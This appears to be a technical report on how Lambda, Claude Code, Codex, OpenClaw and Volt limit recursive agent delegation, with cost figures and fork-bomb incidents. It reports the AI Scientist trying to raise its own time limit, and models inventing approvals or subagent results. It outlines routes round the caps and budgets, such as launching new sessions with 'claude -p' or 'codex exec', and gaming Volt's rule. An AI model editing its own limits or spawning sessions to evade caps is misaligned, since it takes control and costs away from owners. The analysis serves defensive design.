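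*Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, by Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande, uses the example of a shop whose function reads new orders from one queue and should write processed orders to another. Because of a configuration mistake, it writes them back to the first queue. Each processed order then triggers the function again, and the loop runs until someone notices. The FinOps Foundation's *Catching and Preventing AWS Lambda Looping* describes a team that installed a faulty function on the Friday before a long weekend. The function looped for days, and together with the analytics it triggered, it cost over $10,000. Lambda alone had never cost the team more than $500 a month.

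Since July 2023, Lambda has stopped many such loops by default. It uses a trace header, a line of text that accompanies a request so that engineers can follow it between services. One field, called Lineage, might read "43e12f0f:5". The first part is a code for the function, and the second means that this function has already run five times because of the same original event. The count travels as follows:

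1. Lambda runs the function and makes the current trace header available to it.
2. The function sends a message through AWS's software library, which copies the header onto the request.
3. The queue stores the header with the message and passes both to Lambda.
4. Lambda reads the count before it runs the function again.

At launch, AWS (2023) gave the limit as 16 recursive calls. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* now gives it as "approximately 16". Once a chain of requests reaches the limit, Lambda blocks the next run in that chain, but other events can still trigger the function. The queue retries the blocked message a set number of times. If the owner has set up a separate queue for failed messages, the message then moves there, and the owner can inspect the preserved order.

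Lambda immediately counts the blocked run in a metric, and the owner can set an alarm on that metric. The email and the notice on the account's health page can take up to three and a half hours, and Lambda sends at most one email per function every 24 hours. The delay matters little once Lambda has stopped the loop.

#### Where the count gets lost

The count survives only if every service along the way passes the header on and the function uses a recent enough version of the library. At launch, the feature covered two messaging services, SQS and SNS, and functions that call each other directly. AWS (2024) added the file store S3, and the current list also includes custom event buses in EventBridge, which routes events between programs. DynamoDB, AWS's database, is not on the list, so Lambda cannot detect a loop in which a function writes to a table and the change triggers the function again.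 AWS advises customers to set alarms for unusual spending and for sudden jumps in the number of runs. AWS (2026) extended the feature to all its commercial regions in August 2026.

The counter stops intentional loops as well as accidental ones. A user on the AWS re:Post forum had built two functions that took turns fetching pages of data until none were left, and they began to stop after the sixteenth run, although an identical setup in another region ran well past sixteen. Customers who wanted such loops at first had to ask AWS to turn detection off for their whole account. Since August 2024, they have been able to turn it off for individual functions, according to AWS (2024).

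The limit of 16 applies to depth, so it does little to stop a function that starts multiple copies of itself. If each run writes two messages back to the function's own queue, the library copies the same count onto both, and each branch continues separately. Sixteen generations then contain 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^15 = 65,535 runs. A chain that calls a different function at every step would not trigger the limit, because the count only covers repeated runs of the same function.

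When Lambda passes a function several queue messages at once, it uses the highest count among them. If that count is over the limit, Lambda blocks the whole batch, including messages that were not part of any loop.

A harness could use a similar counter to limit agents that start other agents from a script, since a limit on its spawning tool doesn't cover them. It could store the current depth in an environment variable, a named value that child processes normally inherit, and refuse to start when the depth is too high. For an agent on another machine, the request would have to include the depth, as it does in Lambda. In both cases, the program that starts the next agent could reset the count. For instance, the AWS library does not add its header if the request already has one, so a function could send a new header without the count. Such a counter works well against accidental loops, but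 a program can be written to evade it.

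## Claude Code's limits on nested subagents

Claude Code's harness counts delegation depth itself. It can do this because it starts every subagent in a session, whereas Lambda relies on each child to pass a counter along. As of late November 2026, the default settings allow three layers of subagents below the main conversation and 20 subagents running at once, with no limit on the total number. Anthropic reached these defaults after five changes in two months.

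### From one layer to five and back

Until June 2026, subagents could not start other subagents. The blogger JessYT explains in *Claude Code Subagents Can Now Spawn Their Own Subagents* that the main conversation had to divide up all the work. The table shows how the defaults then changed, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026). The last column gives the largest tree each set of defaults permits if every agent starts five others.

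| From | Layers of subagents | Running at once | Started per session | Largest tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 10 June | 1 | No limit | No limit | 5 |
| 10 June (v2.1.172) | 5 | No limit | No limit | 3,905 |
| 17 July | 5 | No limit | 200 | 200 |
| 21 July (v2.1.217) | 1 | 20 | 200 | 5 |
| 24 July (v2.1.219) | 3 | 20 | 200 | 155 |
| 7 August | 3 | 20 | No limit | 155 |

Anthropic limited nesting to five layers "to prevent runaway concurrent trees", but did not limit the number of children. The first version did not apply the limit to foreground subagents, whose parents wait for them to finish, so these could keep nesting indefinitely. The briefing site Matins (2026) listed a fix in mid-June that extended the limit to them.

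On 1 July, Anthropic made background subagents the default for everyone. A week later, it made agents less likely to hand their entire task to another subagent. Such a handoff adds a layer and its cost without dividing the work. On 17 July, Anthropic introduced the first limit on total subagent starts, 200 per session, "to stop runaway delegation loops".

Version 2.1.217 then introduced the cap of 20 and turned nesting off by default. Anthropic said the cap was meant to stop one message from launching an unbounded number of background agents. Three days later, version 2.1.219 raised the default to three layers of nesting. Anthropic gave no reason for the change in its release notes. Ishikawa (2026) warned in *Claude Code v2.1.219 Major Updates* that people who delegate research might now get grandchild and great-grandchild agents they had not intended. The same release introduced Claude Opus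 5, which delegates more readily than its predecessors.

Anthropic removed the cap of 200 subagents per session on 7 August so that long sessions could keep starting new agents. A lifetime cap stops ordinary work as well as runaway loops, since a session that starts 70 subagents a day reaches 200 on the third day. The limit on web searches also began on 17 July at 200 per session, but since October the allowance in interactive sessions has refilled at 100 searches an hour. A refilling allowance for subagents would likewise let a long session continue while slowing down a runaway loop.

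### What happens at the limit

Users can change the depth limit by setting CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH to the number of subagent layers they want below the main conversation. A value of 1 turns nesting off. According to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces the limit by withholding the Agent tool, which starts subagents, from any subagent at the lowest permitted layer. That subagent does the work itself and returns one summary.

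Forks are an exception because they keep the Agent tool at the depth limit, though any call they make to it returns an error. A fork is a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far instead of a fresh brief. Its instructions and tool list are identical to its parent's, so the model provider can reuse text it has already processed and charge less for it. Forks probably keep the tool because removing it would break that match.

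Claude Code also enforces its cap on running subagents with an error. While 20 are running, the next call to the Agent tool fails with the message "Concurrent subagent limit reached" and an instruction not to retry. Claude then does the work itself or asks the user to raise the limit, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026). Linux's error for a full process group doesn't include an instruction not to retry.

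Refusing the call also avoids a deadlock. Suppose the main conversation starts five subagents, and each tries to start five more. A parent waiting for its children has not finished, so it presumably still counts as running. The first 15 of the 25 calls succeed, which brings the total to 20, and the other ten fail. If Claude Code queued calls instead, the 15 subagents in the second layer could each request a child and wait for it while their five parents waited for them, and no place would ever become free. Because the calls fail, the second layer can do its own work, and the tree may stay far below the 155 subagents that the depth limit permits.

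### Agents outside the cap

The cap can block only subagents that Claude starts with the Agent tool. Anthropic lists several exceptions:

- Sessions with ultracode on have no cap. Ultracode is a mode that users can switch on in the menu for Claude's effort level.
- Forks that a user starts with the command /subtask take up a place, but the cap never blocks them.
- A finished subagent that resumes takes a new place without a check, so resuming can push the number above 20.
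- Workflow agents and teammates have limits of their own. A workflow is a script that starts agents, and teammates are sessions that Claude starts and supervises as a group.

Claude can resume a finished subagent by sending it a message, without a new call to the Agent tool. A subagent with the messaging tool can resume another the same way. If the user stopped a subagent, it does not restart when Claude messages it.

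Anthropic describes Claude Code's workflow size setting as a guideline, not an enforced cap. In July, the default target was fewer than 15 agents. In September, Anthropic lowered that figure to 10 and chose a smaller size for its Pro plan. Each workflow run also has a limit on how many agents can run at once, which users can raise to 256. Ordinary subagents at any depth cannot start workflows because Claude Code removes the tool for doing so.

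An agent can also get around both limits by starting new sessions with "claude -p", and even a subagent at the depth limit can do this if it has a shell. Anthropic applies the cap of 20 concurrent subagents to each session and counts depth from the session's main conversation. Each new session would therefore presumably allow another three layers and 20 subagents, so ten sessions could run 200 subagents at once.

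Even a session that does almost nothing costs money. When Ishikawa used "claude -p" to have Opus 5 reply "OK", it used about 36,000 tokens and cost 22 cents. A repeat cost 2 cents because the provider reused text it had already processed. Starting a thousand such sessions from a script would cost between $18 and $215 before any of them did useful work. An owner can prevent this by starting Claude Code with --restricted, which removes the tools that run commands, but the agent then cannot run tests either.

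### What a subagent may do

Each session has a permission mode, which determines what Claude Code does without asking the user. In default mode, it asks before actions such as editing a file. The acceptEdits mode approves file edits, and bypassPermissions approves nearly everything. In auto mode, a classifier model reviews tool calls and decides whether to allow them. A subagent inherits the main conversation's mode unless the subagent's definition file sets another.

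Even then, Claude Code ignores the subagent's own permission setting whenever the main conversation is in bypassPermissions, acceptEdits or auto mode, according to Anthropic. For example, if a user defines a reviewer that should ask before every change, but the main conversation bypasses permissions, the reviewer bypasses them too. The setting also has no effect in a typical terminal session, because since 28 September interactive sessions have started in auto mode unless the user chooses another.

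In auto mode, the classifier applies the main conversation's rules to a subagent's tool calls and reviews the subagent's report before Claude receives it. Since June, it has also reviewed each subagent before launch. Until then, according to Anthropic, a subagent could request a blocked action without review.

If the main conversation is in default mode, a subagent's own setting usually applies, and it can be looser. For example, a subagent set to acceptEdits can change files without asking, even though the main conversation has to ask. Claude Code blocks such a subagent from switching to bypassPermissions, but it does not guarantee attenuation, the rule that a child's permissions cannot exceed its parent's. Claude Code ignores the mode setting for subagents that come with plugins, for security reasons.

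Tool lists restrict a subagent in every mode, but a reviewer subagent that has a shell and no editing tool can still change files through the shell. It may also be able to start a child subagent with more tools than it has. Anthropic states that subagents inherit the tools available in the main conversation, and advises removing the Agent tool from a reviewer that should stay read-only.

Listing the types of subagents that a subagent may start does not solve this. If an agent runs as the main conversation, the entry "Agent(worker, researcher)" in its tool list limits it to those two types. In a subagent's definition, Claude Code accepts the same entry but ignores the names in parentheses, so the subagent can start other types as well. To block a type, the owner has to deny it in the session's settings.

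Approvals can also spread from one subagent to the rest of the session. Until 22 June, Claude Code automatically denied permission requests from background subagents. It now shows them in the main session and names the subagent that is asking. The user can approve or deny a single call, but an answer that lasts for the session applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. If a user lets one subagent upload code for the rest of the session, every other agent in the session that can make the call has the same permission.

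### What comes back and what keeps running

A subagent may read a web page or file that contains instructions aimed at the main conversation and repeat them in its report. Since 18 September, Claude Code has put each report under a header that marks it as a subagent's work. The header includes a notice that instructions and claims of approval in the report do not carry the user's authority.

Claude Code also scans each report before Claude reads it. If text imitates the harness's own messages, the scan inserts a backslash so that Claude reads it as ordinary text. If a report mentions settings that loosen permissions, the scan adds a warning line. Anthropic notes that the scan removes nothing and does not determine whether the text is malicious.

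Background subagents report back through automatic notifications. Since July, these have included a statement that no human input has occurred, so that Claude does not act on an approval invented in the transcript. Anthropic also changed how Claude handles unfinished subagents, because Claude had sometimes made up their results instead of waiting for them. A subagent follows directions from the agent that launched it, but those directions do not count as the user's approval.

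These labels help only if the model acts on them. A tool call prompted by a malicious report still has to pass the session's permission checks, which are the stronger defence. But in bypassPermissions mode, those checks allow nearly every call, so the labels matter more.

In an interactive terminal session, a subagent waits for its background children, but in a session run with "claude -p", it waits only for foreground children. A background child can then keep running after the subagent finishes and report to the main conversation instead, much as Linux gives an orphaned process a new parent.

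Shell commands can outlast a subagent's turn as well. When a background subagent runs a command for more than three minutes, Claude Code moves it to the background and notifies the subagent when it ends. Anthropic changed the time limit on background commands three times within a month:

- On 3 September, it removed a one-hour limit on commands started by subagents.
- On 29 September, it gave all background commands a limit of 30 minutes by default and two hours at most.
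- On 2 October, it restricted that limit to unattended sessions.

A server that a subagent starts during a terminal session can therefore run until the session ends. When the user exits, Claude Code signals background commands to stop and, since 14 October, kills any that are still running 1.5 seconds later. Before that change, some could keep running after the user exited in fullscreen mode. On Linux, users can also have Claude Code run shell commands in a cgroup with a memory limit. This option is off by default and doesn't limit the number of processes.

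### What remains unlimited

Claude Code enforces the depth limit strictly, but only for subagents within one session. The cap of 20 subagents running at once has exceptions but still protects against a sudden burst. There is no separate limit on how many children one agent can start, or on the total number of subagents, so one agent can start hundreds as earlier ones finish.

An owner who wants a limit on the total can build one with a hook, a script that Claude Code can run before every tool call, including calls by subagents. The script could count calls to the Agent tool and block them after the two-hundredth. By default, Claude Code lets a call through if the hook times out or crashes, so the owner should also use the option to block on failure, which Anthropic added on 8 October. The count would still miss resumed subagents, because Claude resumes them with a message rather than an Agent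 call.

On a subscription, a subagent's requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, so starting more subagents does not increase the allowance. But since August, Claude Code has automatically continued sessions when a usage limit resets, so a loop could use up one allowance overnight, pause, and then start on the next. Users can turn this off, and they can also set a dollar limit with `--max-budget-usd`. Organizations that route requests through Anthropic's gateway can also give a group of developers a shared monthly budget in addition to their individual limits.

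Claude Code sets no overall time limit in a local terminal session. Owners can use the maxTurns setting to limit how many turns a subagent takes. When a subagent reaches that limit, Claude Code marks its output as partial, and Claude can resume the subagent.

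## Codex, OpenClaw and a rule that each delegated task must shrink

Through mid-2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex allowed one layer of subagents by default. By September, OpenAI's guide no longer listed a depth setting, and the main remaining limit was on how many subagents could be open at once. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, limits depth, how many children each agent can have, and how many agents run at once. The coding agent Volt has no depth limit and instead requires a subagent to keep part of any task it delegates.

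### Codex drops its depth setting

OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* gives Codex's defaults in April 2026 as a maximum depth of 1 and a maximum of six open agent threads. A thread is one agent's conversation. At that depth, the main session could start subagents, but they could not start their own. The code change *Add configurable agent spawn depth* lets users choose the depth limit and switches off the delegation tools for any subagent that has reached it, much as Claude Code does.

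OpenAI advised users to keep the depth at 1 unless they specifically needed recursion. It warned that a higher limit can turn a broad instruction to delegate into "repeated fan-out", which uses more tokens, time and local computing power. For example, if a user asks for one agent per topic, the main session might start three. If those three can also delegate, each may split its topic among three more, and the job grows from 3 subagents to 12. OpenAI noted that deeper recursion still carries cost and predictability risks even with the thread cap.

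A single layer of subagents can still be large. Codex has an experimental tool that starts one subagent for each row of a table, with a default time limit of 30 minutes per row. If a table had 1,772 rows, one for each entry in Lumer and Paul's document, six subagents at a time could work for up to 148 hours without breaking any of these limits.

By September 2026, OpenAI had removed the maximum depth from its guide. A new setting caps the number of subagent threads open in one session, not counting the main thread, and Codex chooses the cap if the user does not. The old thread setting still works as an alias. The new setting also appears in the second version of Codex's multi-agent tools. CSDN's *这篇文档按一个真实场景来讲 Codex 的 MultiAgent V2*, a Chinese guide to that version, quotes the tool description given to the model, according to which a new subagent has the same tools as its parent and can start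 subagents itself.

OpenAI made a similar choice in its API, which lets developers' own programs use its models. A developer can allow a model to start subagents and set how many may be active at once. The default limit is three, counting subagents at every level of the tree, and OpenAI recommends that number for most work. It sets no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of subagents.

| Limit | Codex, mid-2026 | Codex, September 2026 | OpenAI's API, November 2026 |
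|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of subagents | 1 | No setting listed | No fixed limit |
| Subagents at once | 6 open threads | The user or Codex chooses | 3 active |
| Total started | No setting listed | No setting listed | No fixed limit |

If each subagent runs for two minutes, the API's default still lets 90 start every hour. OpenAI's earlier warning about relying on a thread cap still applies. Its guide does not explain why the depth setting disappeared.

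A cap on running agents restricts some deep chains. If each agent waits for its child, every agent in the chain presumably counts toward the cap, so a cap of three stops the chain at the third layer. In the API, the cap counts only active subagents, so an agent that starts a child and then finishes its turn no longer counts. Codex counts open threads, so a finished subagent may still count until Codex closes its thread.

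#### When Codex delegates

In mid-2026, Codex started subagents only if the user explicitly asked. It now also starts them when a skill (a reusable set of instructions) or a project's AGENTS.md file calls for them, so a repository's author can cause another person's Codex to start subagents.

With Ultra, the highest reasoning setting, ChatGPT can also delegate on its own initiative when parallel work would clearly improve speed or quality. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, describes a "proactive" mode in Codex that works the same way. The model receives a notice that any earlier instruction to wait for the user's request "no longer applies". Vaughan attributes a surge in token use described in a bug report to this mode, and advises users not to turn it on without a token budget. *CoAgent and the Concurrency Problem Your Parallel Agents Are Ignoring* (Vaughan,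 2026) reports that, since version 0.144.0, Codex has warned users who combine Ultra with many concurrent agents.

A Codex subagent inherits its parent session's sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses its commands can reach. A user can define a reviewer subagent with read-only access, but any permission choice the user made during the session overrides the reviewer's file. If the user has switched to full access, the reviewer apparently gets full access too. In unattended runs, an action that needs a new approval fails, and the parent receives the error.

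### One token budget for the whole tree

OpenAI has been developing a token limit for Codex that would hold for a tree of agents of any shape. The user sets the number of tokens for a rollout, which is one run of Codex with all its agents. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration file from September 2026, lists the limit as under development and off by default.

The main agent and its subagents draw on the same total, as rka-oai (2026), in *track and remind shared rollout budgets*, explains in the proposal for the code. After each model response, Codex charges the budget

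*w*₁ × (output tokens) + *w*₂ × (new input tokens),

where new input is text that the provider has not already processed and stored. Both weights are 1 unless the user changes them. The model gets a reminder of the remaining budget at the start and, by default, each time the agents have used another tenth of it.

Because the total is shared, starting more subagents does not increase it. But the limit is soft, because agents already running can exceed it. In *abort turns when rollout budgets expire* (rka-oai, 2026), the agent whose response uses up the budget stops at once, but Codex does not interrupt the others. Each can finish its current response and stops when Codex records the tokens used. With a main agent and six subagents, and responses that use 20,000 tokens each, the tree could overshoot by almost 140,000 tokens, or almost 14% of a one-million-token budget. The overshoot would grow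 with the number of agents running. The budget stays empty afterwards, so any later turn also stops after one response.

The count differs from the bill in two ways. The budget doesn't count stored input, although providers usually charge a reduced price for it. An agent with 100,000 tokens of stored conversation that makes 50 more model calls rereads five million tokens, and none of them count toward the budget. Providers also usually charge more per token for output than for input, while the default weights treat them equally. A user can correct for this by raising the weight on output to match the price list.

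The budget covers the agents in one rollout. An agent with shell access could run `codex exec`, which starts an unattended session, and the new session would presumably have its own budget.

### OpenClaw's three limits

OpenClaw lets subagents nest five layers deep by default. Each agent can have up to five active children, and up to eight subagents can run at once in total, according to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. An owner can lower the depth limit but not raise it above five, and can raise the limit on children to as many as 20.

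The depth and child limits alone would allow 3,905 descendants at the same time, the same number that Claude Code's five layers allowed if every agent started five others. With 20 children per agent, the figure would be 3,368,420. The cap of eight therefore provides almost all of the machine's protection, and it is the only one of the three limits that covers the whole tree.

However, the cap limits only how many subagents run at once. Subagents above it appear to wait in a queue, so all 3,905 could eventually run. At two minutes each, eight at a time, they would need more than 16 hours. The total could also exceed 3,905, because the child limit counts only active children. An agent with five children can start a sixth once one of them finishes.

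Owners can also set a time limit for each subagent. OpenClaw's sample configuration uses 15 minutes, and a value of zero removes the limit. Delivering a result has a separate timeout, which is two minutes in the sample. Neither setting limits how long the whole tree runs, because each new subagent gets its own time limit.

OpenClaw enforces its depth limit by denying agents at the deepest permitted level the tools to start and manage subagents. Changes to the limit also apply to existing subagents, so an owner who notices a growing tree can lower the limit to 1 to prevent those subagents from starting more.

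#### Results and stopping

A subagent reports only to its direct parent, which combines its children's reports into one before reporting to its own parent. No agent sees its grandchildren's reports. A finding from the fifth layer passes through four other subagents and the main agent before it reaches the user. If each of these five agents preserved 90% of the important details, only about 59% would arrive. Lan and colleagues' requirement that subagents cite a source for every important conclusion would help, provided every agent on the way up kept the citations.

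OpenClaw notifies a parent agent when a child finishes, so the parent does not need to keep checking. OpenClaw advises against loops that repeatedly list the sessions or sleep, because they could use up model calls without doing any work. If a result arrives after the parent has given its final answer, the parent should send a fixed reply that OpenClaw does not pass on to the user.

When the user cancels an agent that has started others, OpenClaw also cancels its descendants. Typing /stop in the main chat cancels all the subagents below that chat, and resetting a conversation cancels its unfinished subagents. If OpenClaw cannot cancel all of them during a reset, it reports a failure before clearing the conversation, so that the conversation doesn't disappear while subagents are still working and the user can look at the remaining tasks and try again.

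After a restart, OpenClaw ignores stale records of parent and child sessions. Otherwise, a list of running subagents could include ones that no longer exist.

#### Shared credentials

Every subagent has access to the installation's shared credentials. OpenClaw loads the credentials of the agent whose identity the subagent uses, and adds the shared ones only where that agent has none of its own. An owner can give an agent a separate key, but cannot deny it access by leaving a key out if a shared one exists. OpenClaw does not yet support complete separation of credentials between agents.

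A subagent also keeps a copy of the tool rules that applied to the person who requested it. If the owner later tightens that person's rules, the running subagent keeps the old version until it receives a new outside message. Current restrictions on the agent, the sandbox and the whole installation still apply, so an owner who wants an immediate change has to tighten one of those or stop the subagent.

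### Requiring each task to shrink

A depth limit stops all recursion at the same layer, whether or not it is useful. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) tries to block only the useless kind. It describes a failure in which an agent passes its entire task to a subagent with the same prompt, the subagent does the same, and none of the agents does any work. Anthropic responded to such handoffs in July by making its agents less likely to attempt them, while Ehrlich and Blackman's coding agent, Volt, checks for them in the harness.

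Before a Volt subagent can start another, it must describe both the work it is handing over and the work it is keeping. If it cannot name any work it is keeping, Volt rejects the call and instructs it to do the work itself. A subagent with 40 files to update could hand over 30 of them, but not all 40.

Ehrlich and Blackman call this the scope-reduction invariant. They argue that it guarantees that every chain of delegation ends, so Volt does not need a depth limit. The argument relies on a property that mathematicians call well-foundedness. An ordering is well-founded if nobody can keep moving to smaller items in it forever. The positive whole numbers have this property, since any countdown from 40 reaches 1 after at most 39 steps. If *s*₁ is the number of files that the first subagent receives, *s*₂ the number that it hands to the next, and so on, the rule requires

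*s*₁ > *s*₂ > *s*₃ > … ≥ 1.

A task with 40 files then allows a chain of at most 40 subagents. The chain gets that long only if each subagent keeps one file and delegates the rest. If each keeps about half, the chain ends after six subagents.

#### Where the guarantee weakens

The proof works for files because their number falls by at least one at every step. Volt, however, receives two descriptions written by the model instead of a count of files, and Ehrlich and Blackman do not explain how Volt checks whether the description of the kept work is good enough. A subagent could keep "checking the result" and hand over everything else, and its child could do the same. Each would keep some real work, but the task would not shrink.

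A quantity can also shrink forever if it does not shrink in whole steps, as in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4. Some tasks grow during the work. An agent asked to improve a codebase may find new problems in every file it opens, so its child can receive a longer list than the parent started with.

The rule should therefore be good at stopping a subagent that copies its instructions into a new prompt. In other cases, it works only if the model whose delegation it is meant to control describes the tasks accurately. A harness could do better when the task has a definite list of parts, which an open-ended research question lacks. For example, it could compare the child's list of files with the parent's and reject the call unless the child's list leaves out at least one file and adds none.

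Volt also makes exceptions. The main agent can hand over its whole task, since this adds at most one unnecessary layer. Read-only subagents that explore the code are exempt because they cannot start other subagents. The more important exception is for parallel work. An agent that splits its task between two or more subagents running side by side does not have to state what work it is keeping, because, according to Ehrlich and Blackman, the split creates siblings rather than a chain.

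This is safe if the parts do not overlap. Forty files can be split at most 39 times, into 40 separate parts, so the whole tree has at most 79 agents. But Volt does not check for overlap. If every agent gave its full task to two children, the tenth layer would contain 1,024 subagents.

Another Volt tool, agentic_map, starts a full subagent for every item in a list, and those subagents can use agentic_map too. Ehrlich and Blackman do not describe a scope check for this tool. Without one, an agent could pass on its entire task as a one-item list and recreate the chain that the rule is supposed to prevent. They report that nested calls have never continued endlessly in their own use, and they attribute this to each level working on a smaller unit, such as a repository and then its files.

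Even a perfect version of the rule would limit the length of each delegation chain but not the total number of subagents. A subagent that keeps the job of merging results could start one child after another for as long as it runs.

#### What the evaluation measured

Ehrlich and Blackman tested Volt against Claude Code on OOLONG, a benchmark that requires models to combine information from across long texts. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.6, with the smaller Haiku 4.5 available for simple subtasks. The texts ranged from 8,000 to one million tokens. Volt averaged 74.8 points and Claude Code 70.3. Claude Code did slightly better on the two shortest lengths, while Volt led from 32,000 tokens upwards. Volt's largest lead was 12.6 points, at 512,000 tokens.

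These averages exclude tasks on which Opus 4.6 recognized the test data and answered from memory. With those tasks included, the scores were 74.3 and 72.0.

The comparison gives almost no evidence about the delegation rule. Ehrlich and Blackman attribute Volt's lead mainly to llm_map, a tool that makes a separate model call for each item in a list. Those calls have no tools, so they cannot start subagents. The researchers saw no runaway delegation during the evaluation, but they did not test Volt without the rule or report how often the rule rejected a call. Claude Code did not let subagents start other subagents at the time, so its results could not show what happens without such a rule either.

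### Why step limits do not limit a tree

Developers who build their own agents often use a library that supplies the agent's loop, and most such libraries can stop the loop after a set number of rounds. LangGraph, which represents an agent's work as a graph of connected steps, has a "recursion limit". OpenAI's Agents SDK has a maximum number of turns and reports an error when a run exceeds it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists similar limits in LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen.

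LangGraph's "recursion limit" counts steps, not layers of delegation. The chat program LibreChat uses the same term, and its *Agents Endpoint Object Structure* gives a default of 50 steps per run. When an agent reaches the limit, LibreChat keeps the unfinished work and lets the user continue or get an answer right away.

Fifty steps are a poor substitute for a limit on subagents. If an agent starts one subagent at each step, and every subagent has its own 50 steps, three layers contain

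50 + 2,500 + 125,000 = 127,550

subagents. No agent in this tree exceeds its limit. Meanwhile, an agent that reads 60 files one at a time would hit the limit without starting anything.

A step limit can also fail to stop a single agent if the limit is in the wrong place. For example, a program might ask an agent for an answer, pass it to an evaluator and try again until the evaluator approves. If the agent is limited to ten turns per run but the evaluator never approves, the program keeps starting new ten-turn runs. A LangGraph step limit can fail in the same way, because a loop inside the code for one step counts as a single step, however many times it calls the model.

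### Finding unlimited loops in code

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that looks for such mistakes through static analysis, examining code without running it. They define an infinite agentic loop as a cycle that can keep triggering costly actions, or adding to stored data, without an effective limit. Searching the developer's code for loops can miss these cycles, because a library may be what sends the model's request to a tool and the tool's result back to the model.

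IAL-Scan supports eight agent libraries and works in five stages:

1. It translates a project's code into a common format that records loops, model and tool calls, growing data, exits and limits.
2. It connects these records in a graph, adding the hidden links that the libraries create.
3. It searches the graph for cycles that an agent can enter and that either cost money or add to stored data.
4. It checks whether a limit covers each cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit.
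5. It asks GPT-5.5 to review the remaining candidates. The model can only remove candidates, and IAL-Scan accepts a removal only if the code supports it.

Bisheng, a platform for building applications with language models, calls a model again whenever the previous reply requested a tool. After each web search request, it adds the reply and the tool message to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, which it normally does, but nothing in the program forces it to. Each round also uses more tokens than the last because the conversation has grown.

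The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, with 33.4 million lines of code. The first four stages produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74. Two of the researchers inspected these and confirmed 68, a precision of 91.9%. The confirmed failures were in 47 projects, about 0.7% of those scanned.

| Kind of loop without an effective limit | Confirmed failures |
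|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejected answer | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations among several agents | 14 |
| Workflow steps that lead back to earlier steps | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 |
| Repeated agent runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 |

Most of these loops would be familiar to any programmer. For example, when an assistant published by NVIDIA receives an empty answer, it adds a request for "a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, with no limit on attempts. Delegation belongs to the smallest group, and the researchers do not count it separately. Of the 68 failures, 65 could run up charges and tie up the model service, and 19 could also fill the model's context window.

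A library's limits do not help if developers leave them out or apply them to the wrong part of the program. LangGraph and AutoGen both provide limits, yet projects built with them accounted for 45 of the failures. This figure does not show that the two are riskier than other libraries, because they may be more common in the sample.

The researchers also tried using language models directly to find the failures. Codex, with access to each full repository, found 50 of the 68 failures. It used about 34 times as many tokens as IAL-Scan and hit a time or error limit in 75 of the 264 projects. A simpler method that gave GPT-5.5 one file at a time found 23 failures. Both methods had only three minutes per project, and GPT-5.5 received at most 3,000 characters of each file. The comparison covered only projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so it provides little evidence about failures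 that IAL-Scan misses entirely.

The 68 cases are loops that could run without a limit, but the count does not show how often they do. IAL-Scan also cannot detect an agent that makes no progress for reasons not visible in the code. The larger gap for coding agents is that a developer's scan before release misses programs the agents write as they work, such as a script that runs "claude -p" in a loop.

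## Accidental process explosions on developers' machines

In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a system in which language models propose machine-learning experiments, edit the code, run it and write a paper about the results. Lu, Lu and colleagues report in *The AI Scientist* (2024) that in one run the system wrote an experiment script that launched itself again, and Python processes multiplied until a person intervened. In other runs, experiments exceeded the researchers' time limit, and the system tried to raise the limit in the code instead of speeding up the experiment. The researchers recommended running such code in a strict sandbox.

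The AI Scientist's model wrote the faulty launch code itself. In more recent accounts from developers, the launch command is in a hook, a monitoring script or the harness, and it runs whether or not a model has requested another agent. Prompt instructions cannot prevent these launches, and the harness does not count them toward its subagent limits.

### A startup hook that doubled its sessions

Claude Code can run hooks when a session starts. According to a summary of *Accidentally created my first fork bomb with Claude Code*, a post from around March 2026, one developer's startup hook used "claude -p" to launch two more sessions in the background. The hook was in the settings file that every session reads, so each new session launched another two.

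In a forum discussion of the post, its author, offbyone42, explained that the startup hook was supposed to catch conversations that another hook had missed. That other hook summarized each conversation when it ended, but it did not always run.

After *g* rounds of launches, the newest generation has 2^*g* sessions and the total is 2^(*g*+1) − 1.

| Launches since the original session | New sessions | Total started | Depth by Claude Code's count |
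|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 31 | 0 |
| 8 | 256 | 511 | 0 |

The developer left the desk at 2 a.m. and came back at 11 to a hot, unresponsive computer. Hundreds of sessions were running and memory was full. If each session took ten seconds to launch two more, the eighth generation would have started after 80 seconds, so the machine was probably stuck for most of the night. After a forced restart, the developer deleted the hook and found about $600 in new API charges.

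The bill stayed that low because the computer ran out of memory. Unlike the copies in a classic fork bomb, each session had its own memory. Zheng and colleagues measured 185 MB for Claude Code's harness, and at that size 511 sessions would need about 95 GB.

offbyone42 now summarizes the missed conversations in a batch job. Starting a session no longer starts the job, which breaks the loop.

A hook that runs after every tool call can multiply sessions even faster. If each session makes ten tool calls and the hook launches a new Claude session each time, every generation is ten times as large as the last. A lesson from the programming school egghead, *avoid the dangers of settings pollution in subagents hooks and scripts*, demonstrates this loop and fixes it by launching the child session with a separate settings file that disables all hooks.

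Inserted text can have a similar effect. Trellis, a tool that configures coding agents, added text to Codex sessions that told the agent to dispatch work to subagents, and the subagents received the same text. Trellis's developers removed the instruction and kept a notice that tells subagents to skip the rest of the text.

### Why each new session starts at depth 0

When a hook launches a session, the depth count restarts at 0, just as it does when an agent launches one with "claude -p". A session eight launches away from the original can therefore still start three layers of subagents.

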